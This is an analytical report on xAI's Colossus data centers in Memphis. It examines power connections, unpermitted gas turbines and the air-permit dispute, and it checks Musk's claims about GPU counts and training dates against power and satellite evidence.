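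The connection is probably working, because TVA's post welcomes the customer, and a utility would be unlikely to do that before it could supply the power. The post doesn't give a figure in megawatts. Focal News also describes the new demand as nearly a gigawatt, but it attributes the number to Musk, and neither TVA nor SpaceX had answered its questions about the expected peak load. Musk, who owns a large part of the company, is therefore the only source for the figure. It is still plausible, because it falls within the range MLGW gave in May 2025 and Epoch AI's estimates show that the site could use that much power.

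### What the megawatt figures measure

| Figure | Site | When it became public | What kind of number it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | Colossus 1 | Summer 2024 | Planned capacity of the old substation |
| 150 megawatts | Colossus 1 | Summer 2024 | Requested maximum |
| 150 megawatts | Colossus 1 | 7 November 2024 | Maximum approved by TVA |
| 150 megawatts more | Colossus 1 | 7 January 2025 | Requested maximum |
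| 8 plus 142 megawatts | Colossus 1 | By 5 May 2025 | Connected capacity, described as power received |
| 260 to 1,100 megawatts | Colossus 2 | 5 May 2025 | Options under discussion |
| Up to 150 megawatts more | Colossus 1, presumably | 11 February 2026 | Maximum approved by TVA |
| More than 100 megawatts | Colossus 2 | 20 August 2026 | Approval threshold, with the amount undisclosed |
| Less than 160 megawatts | Both | August 2026 | Supply from MLGW, period not stated |
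| Almost 1,000 megawatts | Colossus 2 | 29 November 2026 | Musk's figure for the new connection |

Most of these numbers are the maximum power a customer may take from the grid, often starting at a future date. A site can use much less than its maximum for months, or much more if it has its own generators. The May 2025 figures almost certainly describe the size of the connection rather than actual use, although MLGW writes that xAI "is receiving" 8 and 142 megawatts. They add up to exactly the amount TVA had approved, which measurements of actual use would do only by coincidence, and in the summary of the same document MLGW says that the site is "energized to receive" 150 megawatts.

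A site that draws 150 megawatts around the clock uses 3,600 megawatt-hours a day. If it idles at half power, it uses 1,800, but MLGW's update would be the same either way. Hourly readings would be much more useful for detecting a training run, because a long computation on many chips should show up as weeks of high, fairly steady demand. MLGW presumably has these readings, since it bills xAI for electricity, but its fact sheet and updates don't include any. Hourly readings would also have been incomplete while turbines and batteries supplied part of the load.

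Regional statistics cannot show how much electricity xAI uses. TVA's demand peaked at 34,577 megawatts in January 2024, a record at the time, Saad reports. The 150 megawatts approved for Colossus 1 are just over 0.4 percent of that peak, too little to distinguish from the ordinary effect of a cold morning. Even a gigawatt would be less than 3 percent. Axios reports TVA's figure for all data centers, which made up 18 percent of its industrial load in 2025, but this figure cannot be broken down by company.

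Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reports that executives of xAI and the utility had called the battery the largest in the country but gave few details. It also reports that a July satellite image shows 720 Megapacks, a number missing from the utilities' published papers. A battery that large can absorb power at night and release it in the afternoon, so the power supplied by the grid can differ from the power the chips use in a given hour.

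### The contracts and studies that stayed closed

MLGW's fact sheet lists seven agreements it had signed with xAI by the summer or early fall of 2024: four for electric service, one for water, one for gas and one for the use of its gas pipeline. NPR asked for the same number of contracts, and MLGW refused to hand them over. The public therefore knew that the contracts existed and what each was for, but not the amounts, dates or penalties in them. The four electricity agreements might, for instance, have shown the stages in which xAI expected to add load.

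The terms of the demand response agreement are also not public. MLGW confirmed in May 2025 that it, TVA and xAI had signed one, and Lyash had mentioned the 30 minutes' notice, but neither said how often TVA could require xAI to cut its load or by how much. A log of these calls would show when the site ran on its own power. The system impact studies are harder to obtain because MLGW says federal law protects them. TVA has not released the terms of its agreement with MZX Tech.

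That last agreement also changes whom the public has to ask for information. Much of the information about Colossus 1 came from MLGW, whose chief executive answers questions at city council meetings and whose files fall under Tennessee's records law. TVA is a federal agency, so requests for its records fall under the Freedom of Information Act. Unlike the state law, that act does not require requesters to be Tennessee citizens, but it allows agencies to withhold a company's confidential commercial information.

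## Gas turbines in Memphis that ran without a permit

On 19 July 2024, after people nearby had reported gas turbines at the new data center, SELC attorney Sami Harrell asked the Shelby County Health Department for its records on 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road. A county attorney replied on 1 August that the department had no construction or operating applications for the address and "no meeting notes pertaining to the xAI project". Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024) quoted the reply in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter to the department from SELC and the community groups it represented. SELC's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, dates the request to 1 August, but the county's reply refers to a request of 19 July.

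The answer to the request did not reveal whether there were turbines on the site, but by then they had been there for at least seven weeks. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online guide to the permit and the court papers, reproduces counts that SELC later made from satellite images. The earliest count is 16 turbines on 12 June 2024, one week after the chamber announced the project.

On 10 August, *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (Hardiman, 2024) reported that the department had confirmed the turbines had no air permit. The article also described the gas main that xAI had built to supply them. A source close to xAI told the newspaper that the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days", but did not say who had agreed to this. The department said it had no written records about the turbines.

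### Counting 18 turbines from outside the fence

SELC and the groups sent their letter to Michelle Taylor, the county's health officer, on 26 August. They had counted at least 18 turbines on satellite images from Planet, a subscription service. Four were SMT-130s, a portable model made by Solar Turbines. The model name was legible from the property line, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists an output of 16 megawatts per turbine.

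The evidence for the other 14 was weaker. A technology news story in July had described them as 2.5-megawatt VoltaGrid units. SELC warned that the story apparently relied on an X user's reading of satellite images, and that nobody had publicly verified the model. At those ratings, the four 16-megawatt turbines (64 megawatts) and the 14 smaller ones (35 megawatts) totaled 99 megawatts. Three more turbines seemed to be on site but not yet running.

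The turbine count was sound, but the capacity estimate was probably too low. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, SELC's later filings identify the 14 small turbines as Caterpillar units of 5.2 megawatts each, about twice the size the X user had suggested. The filings also put the SMT-130 at about 16.5 megawatts. At those ratings, the 18 turbines could produce almost 139 megawatts.

The difference affects estimates of how much computing the site could support. With 99 megawatts from turbines and the maximum of 50 from the grid, xAI would have been 46 megawatts short of the 195 that Epoch AI's estimate implies for the whole site that September, so an analyst might doubt that all the chips could run at once. With 139 megawatts from turbines, the shortfall would have been only 6. SELC's estimate of about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year had the same weakness because it used VoltaGrid's emissions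 guarantee for the small units. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog, and even 130 tons would have made the site the county's ninth-largest source.

### The 364-day allowance and the nonroad engine

No one had named the rule behind the 364 days. SELC thought it was probably the Clean Air Act's exemption for "nonroad engines". The act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires permits for stationary sources, which do not include nonroad engines. A press release from the NAACP (2025) lists construction equipment, smaller backup generators and lawn mowers as typical examples. Some larger engines can also qualify if they operate at a site for less than a year and meet other conditions, which would explain the 364 days.

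SELC objected that the act's definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to a federal performance standard for new stationary equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has such a standard for combustion turbines that can take in more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat an hour from their fuel. Mounting a turbine on a trailer does not exempt it, because EPA's definition of "stationary" covers any turbine that does not propel itself while working, including one on a vehicle.

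Solar Turbines' data sheet lists the SMT-130's fuel use as 9,630 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At its full output of 16,000 kilowatts, the turbine uses about 154 million Btu an hour, more than 15 times the threshold. At the same efficiency, any turbine above roughly 1 megawatt would exceed the threshold. SELC estimated that the small units use about 24 million Btu an hour, assuming an output of 2.5 megawatts, and the Caterpillar model uses about 60 million. Both figures are above the threshold, so the X user's apparent mistake made no difference to the legal argument.

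The federal standard limits emissions, while Shelby County's EPA-approved rules require a construction permit for a new source of air pollution and count installation as construction. SELC found no exemption in the county's rules for temporary stationary sources. It asked the department to stop the turbines until xAI had a permit, and pointed out that the department had done the same to a cotton gin company in 2021.

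### The health department's reasons, and EPA's 2026 rule

The department first explained its legal reasoning in writing on 2 July 2025, more than ten months after SELC's letter. *xAI Colossus Memphis* quotes the reply, in which Wasim Khokhar, the department's technical manager, argued that temporary turbines of any size could be nonroad engines. He added that "no exemption is needed" because the permit rules did not apply to nonroad engines or to temporary activities that did not amount to beginning construction.

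SELC responded that the department had left out the part about performance standards when it quoted the federal definition of a nonroad engine. The department had also relied on a rule that EPA proposed in December 2024, but EPA wrote in that proposal that both the existing turbine standard and its planned replacement applied to portable turbines.

xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, made a simpler argument in a chamber webinar in the spring of 2025. According to Politico, which Willison quotes on a technology weblog, Lynn said that temporary sources could stay "for up to 364 days a year" without a permit. Neither Lynn nor the officials who repeated the figure identified a rule that would cover turbines of this size, the NAACP complained that June in *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). The number may come from guidance by EPA's regional office. *xAI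 Colossus Memphis* describes guidance that kept turbines out of a federal operating-permit program if they stayed at a site for fewer than 364 days. That would not by itself remove the local requirement for a construction permit.

The department's best argument is that it had asked EPA. Its lawyer, David Ayliffe, said at a hearing in December 2025 that EPA had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud". EPA was rewriting its turbine standard at the time, so some caution was reasonable. But SELC had the stronger case based on the wording of the act and of EPA's own proposal.

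EPA finished the rewrite a month later. *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. It keeps portable turbines under the standard, at least for now. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* quotes EPA's explanation that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". SELC took the rule as confirmation that xAI's turbines had needed permits all along.

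The exemption could return under the rule. EPA's fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), says portable turbines will be exempt if EPA regulates them as nonroad engines under another part of the act. That depends on a definition of "mobile source turbine" that EPA had not yet adopted in May 2026, according to *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill.

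EPA also created a category for temporary turbines, which may stay at a site for up to 24 months. Swapping one temporary turbine for another does not restart the 24 months. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status retroactively, and the owner can face penalties for not having met the ordinary standard during the whole period. But temporary turbines have much lighter monitoring and reporting requirements. The owner must keep proof at the site that each turbine meets an emissions limit of 25 parts per million. Inspectors can see this proof, but the public cannot.

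EPA also did not decide whether xAI had broken the law in Memphis. It told Floodlight that approving turbines was up to state or local authorities, and Mississippi's regulators maintained that the rule left their exemption intact. A federal court later refused, on 30 October 2026, to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the Mississippi turbines, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

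### The aerial survey of spring 2025

For seven months after SELC's letter, the latest public count was still 18 turbines. In March 2025, a photographer on a flight arranged through SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots who work with conservation organizations, took pictures that showed 35. SELC reported this to the health department in a letter of 9 April, which NBC Miami covered. In a later appeal, SELC put the turbines' combined capacity at more than 420 megawatts, larger than that of some TVA power plants.

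Satellite images showed the increase well before April. *xAI Colossus Memphis* lists 27 turbines on an image from 24 November 2024 and 34 on one from 26 February 2025. An outsider who bought an image each month could have followed the growth as it happened. xAI did not have to report added turbines, so nothing prompted a new count.

In April 2025, xAI did not have permission to operate any turbines at the site, though some coverage implied that it did. Data Center Dynamics wrote that 35 turbines were more than double the 15 that xAI had permission to operate, but the 15 came from an application that the department was still considering.

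Mayor Paul Young soon said that only 15 of the 35 turbines in the photographs were running. Ordinary photographs could not show whether he was right, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. SELC therefore arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. SELC's timeline dates this flight to 24 April, the day before the public hearing on xAI's permit application.

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, and hot surfaces give off more of it than cool ones. A running turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air around it, so the turbine's stack and housing look bright in the image. A machine that has been off for a day looks about as warm as the ground. The pictures showed heat from 33 turbines, according to a Guardian report that Willison mentions.

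A turbine that stopped shortly before the flight can still look warm in a thermal image, and one running at half power may look much like one at full power. A single flight also can't show whether the same turbines ran the next morning. But it is unlikely that 18 turbines had all just shut down when the plane passed over, so the mayor's figure was almost certainly wrong for that day.

The 35 turbines averaged about 12 megawatts each, although individual sizes varied widely. At that average, 33 turbines running at full power would produce almost 400 megawatts, while 15 would produce about 180. The difference of more than 200 megawatts is larger than the grid connection xAI was about to receive, so an analyst who accepted the mayor's count of 15 could have badly underestimated the power available for computing.

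xAI's side was not consistent about the turbines either. In the webinar, Lynn argued that the 35 turbines already on site did not need permits, which suggests that the company did not dispute how many there were. Bobby White of the Greater Memphis Chamber later repeated the mayor's figure of 15 to Inside Climate News, for *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*, a story from July 2025. Some turbines had left by then, so White's number may have been closer to the truth than the mayor's had been in April.

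In early May, with the first 150 megawatts of grid power connected, the chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that turbines were being removed, but that about half of the operating ones would stay to power a second phase of GPUs until another substation was ready that fall. The chamber did not say how many turbines were operating. Half would be seven or eight based on the mayor's count of 15, or 16 or 17 based on the thermal images.

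The turbines' pollution could also be measured from a distance, but weather and other industry affect air-quality readings too, so they are poor evidence of how many turbines were running at the data center. SELC's timeline mentions a study, reported by TIME in August 2025, that used NASA data and found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide in the area after xAI arrived, with the worst episodes in late 2024. According to Memphis Flyer, xAI's lawyers argued at the December hearing that air quality had improved since the turbines came, citing a government website.

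### The application and the permit for 15 turbines

xAI applied for an air permit in January 2025, about six months after it had begun to run the turbines, Wittenberg (2025) noted in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The application covered 15 turbines that would stay at the site. People sent the department more than 2,000 comments, most of them against it, and every commenter at the hearing on 25 April opposed it, by SELC's account. The department issued the permit on 2 July.

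The department had considered only the 15 permanent turbines. It told SELC that the temporary ones were not pertinent to the application, Memphis Flyer reported. This affected how strict the permit had to be, because a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source, and its operator must meet tougher pollution limits and analyze the plant's effect on the surrounding air. The permit lists the 15 turbines' potential emissions as 87.14 tons, so the department treated the site as a new minor source.

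SELC argued that a major source was already operating there. It estimated that 11 turbines not covered by the permit could together emit at least 560 tons a year. If those turbines counted, xAI needed a permit for a major change to an existing plant. The department could leave them out only because it regarded them as nonroad engines, so the exemption mattered for the new permit as well as for the old turbines.

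A satellite image from the day before the permit showed at least 24 turbines on site, according to SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The permit covers 15 turbines, all SMT-130s. SELC's more detailed count for the same date, which *xAI Colossus Memphis* reproduces, lists 26 turbines, of which 11 were SMT-130s. The other 15 were models the permit did not cover, and four of the permitted turbines had apparently not arrived.

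The 364 days had also run out by then, ending on 11 June 2025 if counted from the satellite image of 12 June 2024. Inside Climate News reported that SELC had evidence from thermal satellite images that turbines were already hot that month. On 17 June 2025, SELC sent xAI, on the NAACP's behalf, the notice of intent to sue that the Clean Air Act requires 60 days before a lawsuit. It was hard to tell whether any one turbine had stayed longer than 364 days, because xAI had removed some smaller turbines and brought in three larger ones, and no public record showed when each one arrived.

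### The appeal and the board's vote

On 16 July SELC appealed to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green. The groups asked the board to cancel the permit and to declare that large turbines could not be classed as nonroad engines. Otherwise, they argued, any company could install as many turbines as it liked "without any written approval from the Health Department" (quoted in Tennessee Lookout, 2025).

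The board heard the case for seven hours on 15 December and voted six to one to dismiss it. Accounts of the decision differ. The Tri-State Defender described it as approval of the permit, and The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid* (2025) reported that members were skeptical of the turbines and might change the policy. SELC says the board dismissed the appeal as moot because the unpermitted turbines were gone. Its attorney Amanda Garcia complained after the vote that the board had not considered the law. The permit remained in place, and the board did not decide whether the earlier turbines had been legal.

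The removal of the unpermitted turbines helped xAI at the hearing, but its date is uncertain. SELC's timeline places it after the notice of 17 June, and the satellite image of 1 July shows it was still incomplete. The last unpermitted turbine therefore left during the five and a half months between that image and the hearing. A permit holder would normally have to tell the regulator when it retired a turbine, but an outsider would have to search satellite images to find out when these were removed.

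### An exemption from paperwork

Because the health department exempted the temporary turbines from permits, xAI did not have to document them in an application. If it had applied, the department would have published a notice and invited comments, probably before the turbines ran. Patrick Anderson, a senior attorney at SELC, told Inside Climate News that SELC's staff were confused because "we have not seen a public notice, and we monitor the public notices". Anyone relying on such notices to track the region's power plants would have missed more than 420 megawatts of generation.

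The missing paperwork also made it difficult to enforce the exemption's limit of 364 days on site. In August 2024, the department had no record of when the turbines had arrived, so the best evidence came from SELC's photographs and satellite images.

| Date of observation | Turbines at Colossus 1 | Evidence | When the count became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 16 | Satellite image | July 2025, in SELC's appeal |
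| August 2024 | 18, and apparently three not yet running | Satellite images and a photograph | 26 August 2024 |
| 24 November 2024 | 27 | Satellite image | July 2025, in SELC's appeal |
| 26 February 2025 | 34 | Satellite image | July 2025, in SELC's appeal |
| March 2025 | 35 | Aerial photographs | 9 April 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | 33 giving off heat | Thermal images | April 2025 |
| 1 July 2025 | At least 24 | Satellite image | 2 July 2025 |

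The July 2025 permit lists CTC Property LLC as the holder and identifies the turbines as 15 SMT-130s. Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site* gives their combined capacity as 247 megawatts, or about 16.5 megawatts each. xAI had to install pollution controls by 1 September 2025, and the permit expires on 2 January 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, a reposted news story. The controls use a catalyst to reduce nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, the Tri-State Defender reported. Politico's account of the webinar gives a figure of 9 parts per million for the turbines without the controls.

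The conditions on running the turbines could be more useful for learning about the computing. xAI must report to the department twice a year, keep its monitoring records for five years and stay under a yearly limit on how often the turbines start and stop. The reports should be available through a records request, but a report covering six months can arrive long after a training run has ended. The monitoring records stay with the company unless the department asks for them.

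The permit does not require continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. Each month, xAI calculates its total emissions for the previous 12 months, so three weeks of heavy turbine use would be hard to see in the figure. The department's draft permit for TVA's nearby Allen gas plant was stricter, calling for continuous monitors and limits averaged over three hours. Similar data from Colossus 1 could have shown how heavily xAI ran the turbines each day.

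The permit also doesn't show whether the turbines ran. Memphis Flyer and the chamber described the 15 turbines as backup power, but the permit allows them to operate around the clock. Outsiders again needed a thermal camera to find out, and in late January 2026 Floodlight flew a drone over Colossus 1 and found that some of the permitted turbines were running. TVA's board had not yet approved the second 150 megawatts from the grid, so xAI may still have needed the turbines for everyday power.

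On 7 April 2026, the health department's *PUBLIC NOTICE* (2026) announced that CTC wanted to turn its construction permit into an operating permit, with 12 turbines instead of 15. At 16.5 megawatts each, that would reduce the permitted capacity to about 198 megawatts. The notice gives no reason for the reduction. It also adds EPA's new turbine standard to the permit, which suggests that construction of at least some of the 12 turbines began after 13 December 2024. The public could read the application at the department's office on weekdays between 8:00 and 4:30, and had 30 days to comment.

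## Claims about how many chips were running

The grid and turbine figures put an upper limit on how much computing Colossus 1 could have done, but none of the agencies that collected them needed to know how many chips xAI had. The chip counts came mostly from Musk. Gardizy's *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’* reported that Musk told investors in May 2024 that xAI would join 100,000 chips into a single machine. That number was a target at the time, and Memphis residents had not yet heard of the project.

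### "Training started", 22 July 2024

On 22 July Musk wrote on X that training in Memphis had started at about 4:20 that morning, with "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one server read another's memory without involving the other's processor, and a single fabric is one network that joins all the chips. Musk described the cluster but did not state how many of its chips were in use. Tom's Hardware (2024) took the post to mean that xAI was training on 100,000 H100s.

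Data Center Dynamics (2024) wrote more cautiously of "up to 100,000" GPUs. It cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that around 32,000 were in place. It also doubted that training had begun, because a new cluster needs time for debugging. It pointed out that 420 is one of Musk's running jokes, so even the stated time may be invented.

The figure of 32,000 chips was an estimate based on available power. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, first thought that the cluster could not be running, because the grid was supplying only enough power for about 4,000 GPUs. Patel then found 14 mobile generators in satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) puts the total supply at 43 megawatts, with 35 from the generators, at 2.5 each, and 8 from the grid. Patel thought that this was enough for one "island" of 32,000 chips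 if xAI limited their power somewhat, and that 100,000 chips would need about 155 megawatts.

At 5.2 megawatts per machine, the figure in SELC's later filings, the site would have had about 81 megawatts, enough for about 60,000 chips at the same power per chip. SELC's count for June was also two turbines higher than Patel's. Even if both extra machines were large 16.5-megawatt units, the total would be 114 megawatts, enough for about 85,000 chips. Musk's statement was very probably not true of 100,000 chips that morning, though it may well have been true of some.

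### "Online", 2 September 2024

Musk made a more definite claim next, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. He wrote that over the weekend xAI had "brought our Colossus 100k H100 training cluster online", and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". He added that the cluster would double to 200,000 chips in a few months, including 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

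The Information reported that week that two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power thought fewer than half of the chips were operating, because of limits on electricity or networking equipment. Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (6 September 2024) said the power demands alone probably made it impossible to use all 100,000 chips.

In the last week of September, Semafor cited anonymous people with knowledge of the matter as saying that xAI had just brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time. If they were right, and Musk's post meant that the whole cluster was working together, his post was about three weeks early. The sources may have worked for xAI, so the report is not an independent check. But its date is later and less flattering than Musk's, which makes it more credible.

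### Was there enough power?

The planned grid supply of 50 megawatts and SELC's first estimate of 99 megawatts for the turbines add up to 149 megawatts. Patel's figure of 43 megawatts for 32,000 chips with limited power works out to about 1.34 kilowatts per chip, or 134 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Without the limit, Patel's figure for 100,000 chips is 155 megawatts. Based on these numbers, xAI could have run all 100,000 chips at reduced power, or about 96,000 at full power.

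Demand may have been higher, depending on what the figures cover. In an article on clusters of this size, SemiAnalysis wrote that 100,000 GPUs need more than 150 megawatts of data center capacity and use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 181 megawatts. The 181-megawatt figure presumably includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site is about 195 megawatts.

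The power supply is also uncertain. MLGW planned to have the 50 megawatts ready in August 2024, but in May 2025 it attributed only 8 megawatts to the old substation, so the larger supply may never have arrived as planned. The turbines may also have been more powerful than SELC first thought. The table shows how many chips each combination could have supported, up to 100,000.

| Supply in early September 2024 | Power-limited chips (134 MW per 100,000) | Patel's full-power figure (155 MW) | Epoch AI's whole-site figure (195 MW) |
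|---|---|---|---|
| 107 MW: 8 from the grid, 99 from turbines | 80,000 | 69,000 | 55,000 |
| 149 MW: 50 from the grid, 99 from turbines | 100,000 | 96,000 | 76,000 |
| 189 MW: 50 from the grid, 139 from turbines | 100,000 | 100,000 | 97,000 |

All of these figures are calculated as if the 18 turbines ran at their full rating with none held in reserve. That gives a high estimate of their output, since turbines produce less in hot weather and need maintenance. The figures exclude the three other turbines that SELC thought were not yet running.

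Fifty megawatts from the grid could have run at most about 37,000 chips, so any larger number depended on the turbines. The site could not have powered 200,000 chips that month. Musk's figure of 100,000 was possible, though with little or no margin, so Semafor's "probably" is too strong. Every combination in the table provides enough power for more than half of the chips. If fewer than half were running, as The Information's sources said, the cause was either the network or turbines that were on the site but not producing their full output.

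This kind of calculation cannot confirm the claim, because the number of megawatts would have been the same if half of the chips had not yet been installed.

Epoch AI's reconstruction gives only limited independent support to Musk's September claim. It estimates 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, a fourfold increase in 22 days. The later date is the date of Musk's post, and Epoch AI lists company disclosures among its sources. Its power estimates don't separately confirm the chip counts. They come to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip on both dates, and again when the cluster reached 200,000 chips, so Epoch AI probably calculated the power from the chip counts or the chip counts from the power. The August figure is more informative. It is lower than the 32,000 that SemiAnalysis had estimated three weeks before, and far below what Musk's July post implied.

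### The 122 days and the 19 days

Musk said the job took 122 days but did not say when it began. The company was counting from early May 2024. The timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* starts with groundbreaking that month, and Musk gave the figure when he announced that the cluster had come online over the Labor Day weekend. If the count ended on 2 September, it began on 3 May, but he did not specify the day of that weekend, so the start could also have been 1 or 2 May. Counting back from the start of training on 22 July would instead give 22 March, close to when xAI settled on Memphis.

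xAI has not explained what happened on the day of the "groundbreaking", an odd term for converting an existing factory. The job took at least 131 days if counted from the new road of 24 April. The end date is also debatable. Counting from the same start in May until all the chips ran together gives about 145 days. All of these times are very short by industry standards. xAI writes that others had told it to expect 24 months.

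The 19-day figure, unlike the 122 days, covers only the time between the hardware's arrival and the start of training. Musk used it in an interview with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, which The Stack (2024) covered in July, and defined it as the time "from getting hardware to beginning training". NVIDIA (2024) defined it more exactly in a press release of 28 October, counting from when the first rack rolled onto the floor. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July, halfway through the 122 days, and Musk called the cluster online six weeks after training began. Neither definition includes the number of chips in use on the nineteenth day.

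Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a much bigger claim about the project's speed. Mann (2024), in *Jensen Huang Hails Elon Musk and xAI for Building an AI Supercomputer*, reported that Huang had told the BG2 podcast that month that only Musk could have built the supercomputer. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* quotes Huang at more length: "From the moment that we decided to go ... to training: 19 days." Taken literally, that is wrong, because the chamber had announced the project 47 days before the date Musk gave for the start of training. HotHardware called the remark "a little misleading", but its headline is also wrong about the chips, since the first 100,000 were H100s.

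Much of the disagreement over dates comes from differences in what "training," "online" and "complete" mean. A cluster is training as soon as any of its chips are working on a model. Chips are online when they have power and a network connection, which a builder can provide one hall at a time. Using all of them for a single job is harder, because the network has to keep up and the power supply has to handle thousands of chips changing their load together. Completion depends on the owner's plans, and xAI's timeline uses "Full scale" only for the 200,000 GPUs of February 2025. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, gives September 2024 as the date the first cluster was energized, although according to Musk it had been training since July.

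### Doubling to 200,000, and the newer chips

Nvidia wrote in its October release that xAI was doubling the cluster. By December, press reports differed on whether this had happened. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI supercomputer needs power. Some worry what that could mean* (2024) put the current number of chips at 200,000. Less than four weeks later, Fortune put it at 100,000.

xAI's own account did not resolve this. At the launch of the Grok 3 model in February 2025, the company announced that the doubling had taken 92 days, according to Teslarati. Counted from 2 September, 92 days end on 3 December, which would make The Daily Memphian right. But xAI also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale in February, and 122 plus 92 is only 214. The missing 62 days could mean that the company started its 92-day count in early November, after Nvidia had already described the doubling as under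 way. They could also mean that the chips were in place in December and that xAI counted the cluster as finished two months later.

The same xAI page says the cluster has 200,000 GPUs in one place and 180,000 in another, and calls all of them H100s. Epoch AI, using a breakdown that Musk posted, counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. It also notes that on 17 February xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". That claim is about chips working together, and its figure is a quarter lower than the 200,000 total.

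xAI probably had enough power for 200,000 chips by then. At Patel's 1.55 kilowatts per chip, they would need 310 megawatts, and SELC put the combined capacity of the 35 turbines photographed in March at more than 420 megawatts. The December date is harder to test because the capacity of the 27 turbines in SELC's late November image depends on which models they were.

In July 2025, Musk said xAI had 230,000 GPUs for training Grok, including 30,000 GB200s, Tom's Hardware reported. The GB200 figure is ambiguous because Nvidia uses that name for a unit that combines two of its newer B200 GPUs with another processor, so 30,000 units would hold 60,000 GPUs. Epoch AI reads the claim as 30,000 GPUs, the only reading that fits Musk's total. It counts each as about 2.5 H100s, which added 76,000 H100-equivalents to its estimate for the site.

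| Date | Public claim about Colossus 1 | Epoch AI's estimate, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Musk: training has started, with 100,000 H100s on one network | None until 11 August, then 25,000 | 35 MW on 11 August |
| 2 September 2024 | Musk: 100,000 H100s online | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI: 200,000 GPUs | 200,000 | 278 MW |
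| 22 July 2025 | Musk: 230,000 GPUs | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 17 September 2025 | None | 209,000 | 268 MW |
| 7 November 2025 | None | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic: over 220,000 GPUs | 276,000 | 340 MW |

Epoch AI lowered its estimate in September 2025 because a satellite image showed that xAI had removed some chillers while it was still building new cooling towers. Usable capacity may actually have fallen by a quarter for several weeks, and xAI made no announcement about it. The evidence for Epoch AI's recovery date is weaker. Epoch AI's only explanation in its 7 November entry is that a third substation "was expected to power the building in Fall", and the image that shows the substation connected is from February 2026.

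Anthropic's figure of "over 220,000" is the best corroboration of the total, because Anthropic was about to pay for the chips and had reason to care whether they existed. Anthropic may have taken the number from SpaceX, and it is slightly below Musk's 230,000, but the two figures are close enough that a large exaggeration in 2025 is unlikely.

### Suppliers, an invited visitor and a rival's airplane

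The suppliers added detail in 2024 but little independent evidence. Nvidia said it had built the system with xAI, and its October release advertised the networking equipment it had sold to the project. Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had disclosed how they divided the order, a split that analysts could have compared with each company's sales.

xAI also let a journalist inside. Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, wrote up a filmed tour for ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, and told readers that Supermicro was sponsoring it, an exception to the site's usual independence. A tour like this is good evidence that the halls contain real, working racks, and a viewer can study how they are wired and cooled. It is poor evidence of a total unless the visitor is free to walk every row and count. Kennedy gave the same 100,000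 GPUs and 122 days that Musk had given.

The Information reported that employees of a rival data center company made several passes over the building in a propeller plane, taking photographs and video. They noted the gas turbines and looked for clues to how xAI was cooling the servers. The flight very probably took place, since The Information cited a person with direct knowledge of it and had seen photographs.

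It is less clear who ordered the flight. In The Information's newsletter the same day, the same reporter listed it among the tactics of "OpenAI and other artificial intelligence developers". This looser description does not establish that OpenAI sent the plane. The passengers had much more expertise than a newspaper or a residents' group, but they were looking at the same turbines and cooling equipment that SELC and Epoch AI examined.

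### How far Musk's numbers could be trusted

Musk's totals for chips at Colossus 1 turned out to be roughly right, but his dates were too early. If Semafor's sources were correct, all 100,000 chips were running together about nine weeks after his July post on the start of training and about three weeks after his September claim. An analyst who accepted each number and added about two months to the date would have been more accurate than one who dismissed the claims or one who believed the July post as most readers understood it.

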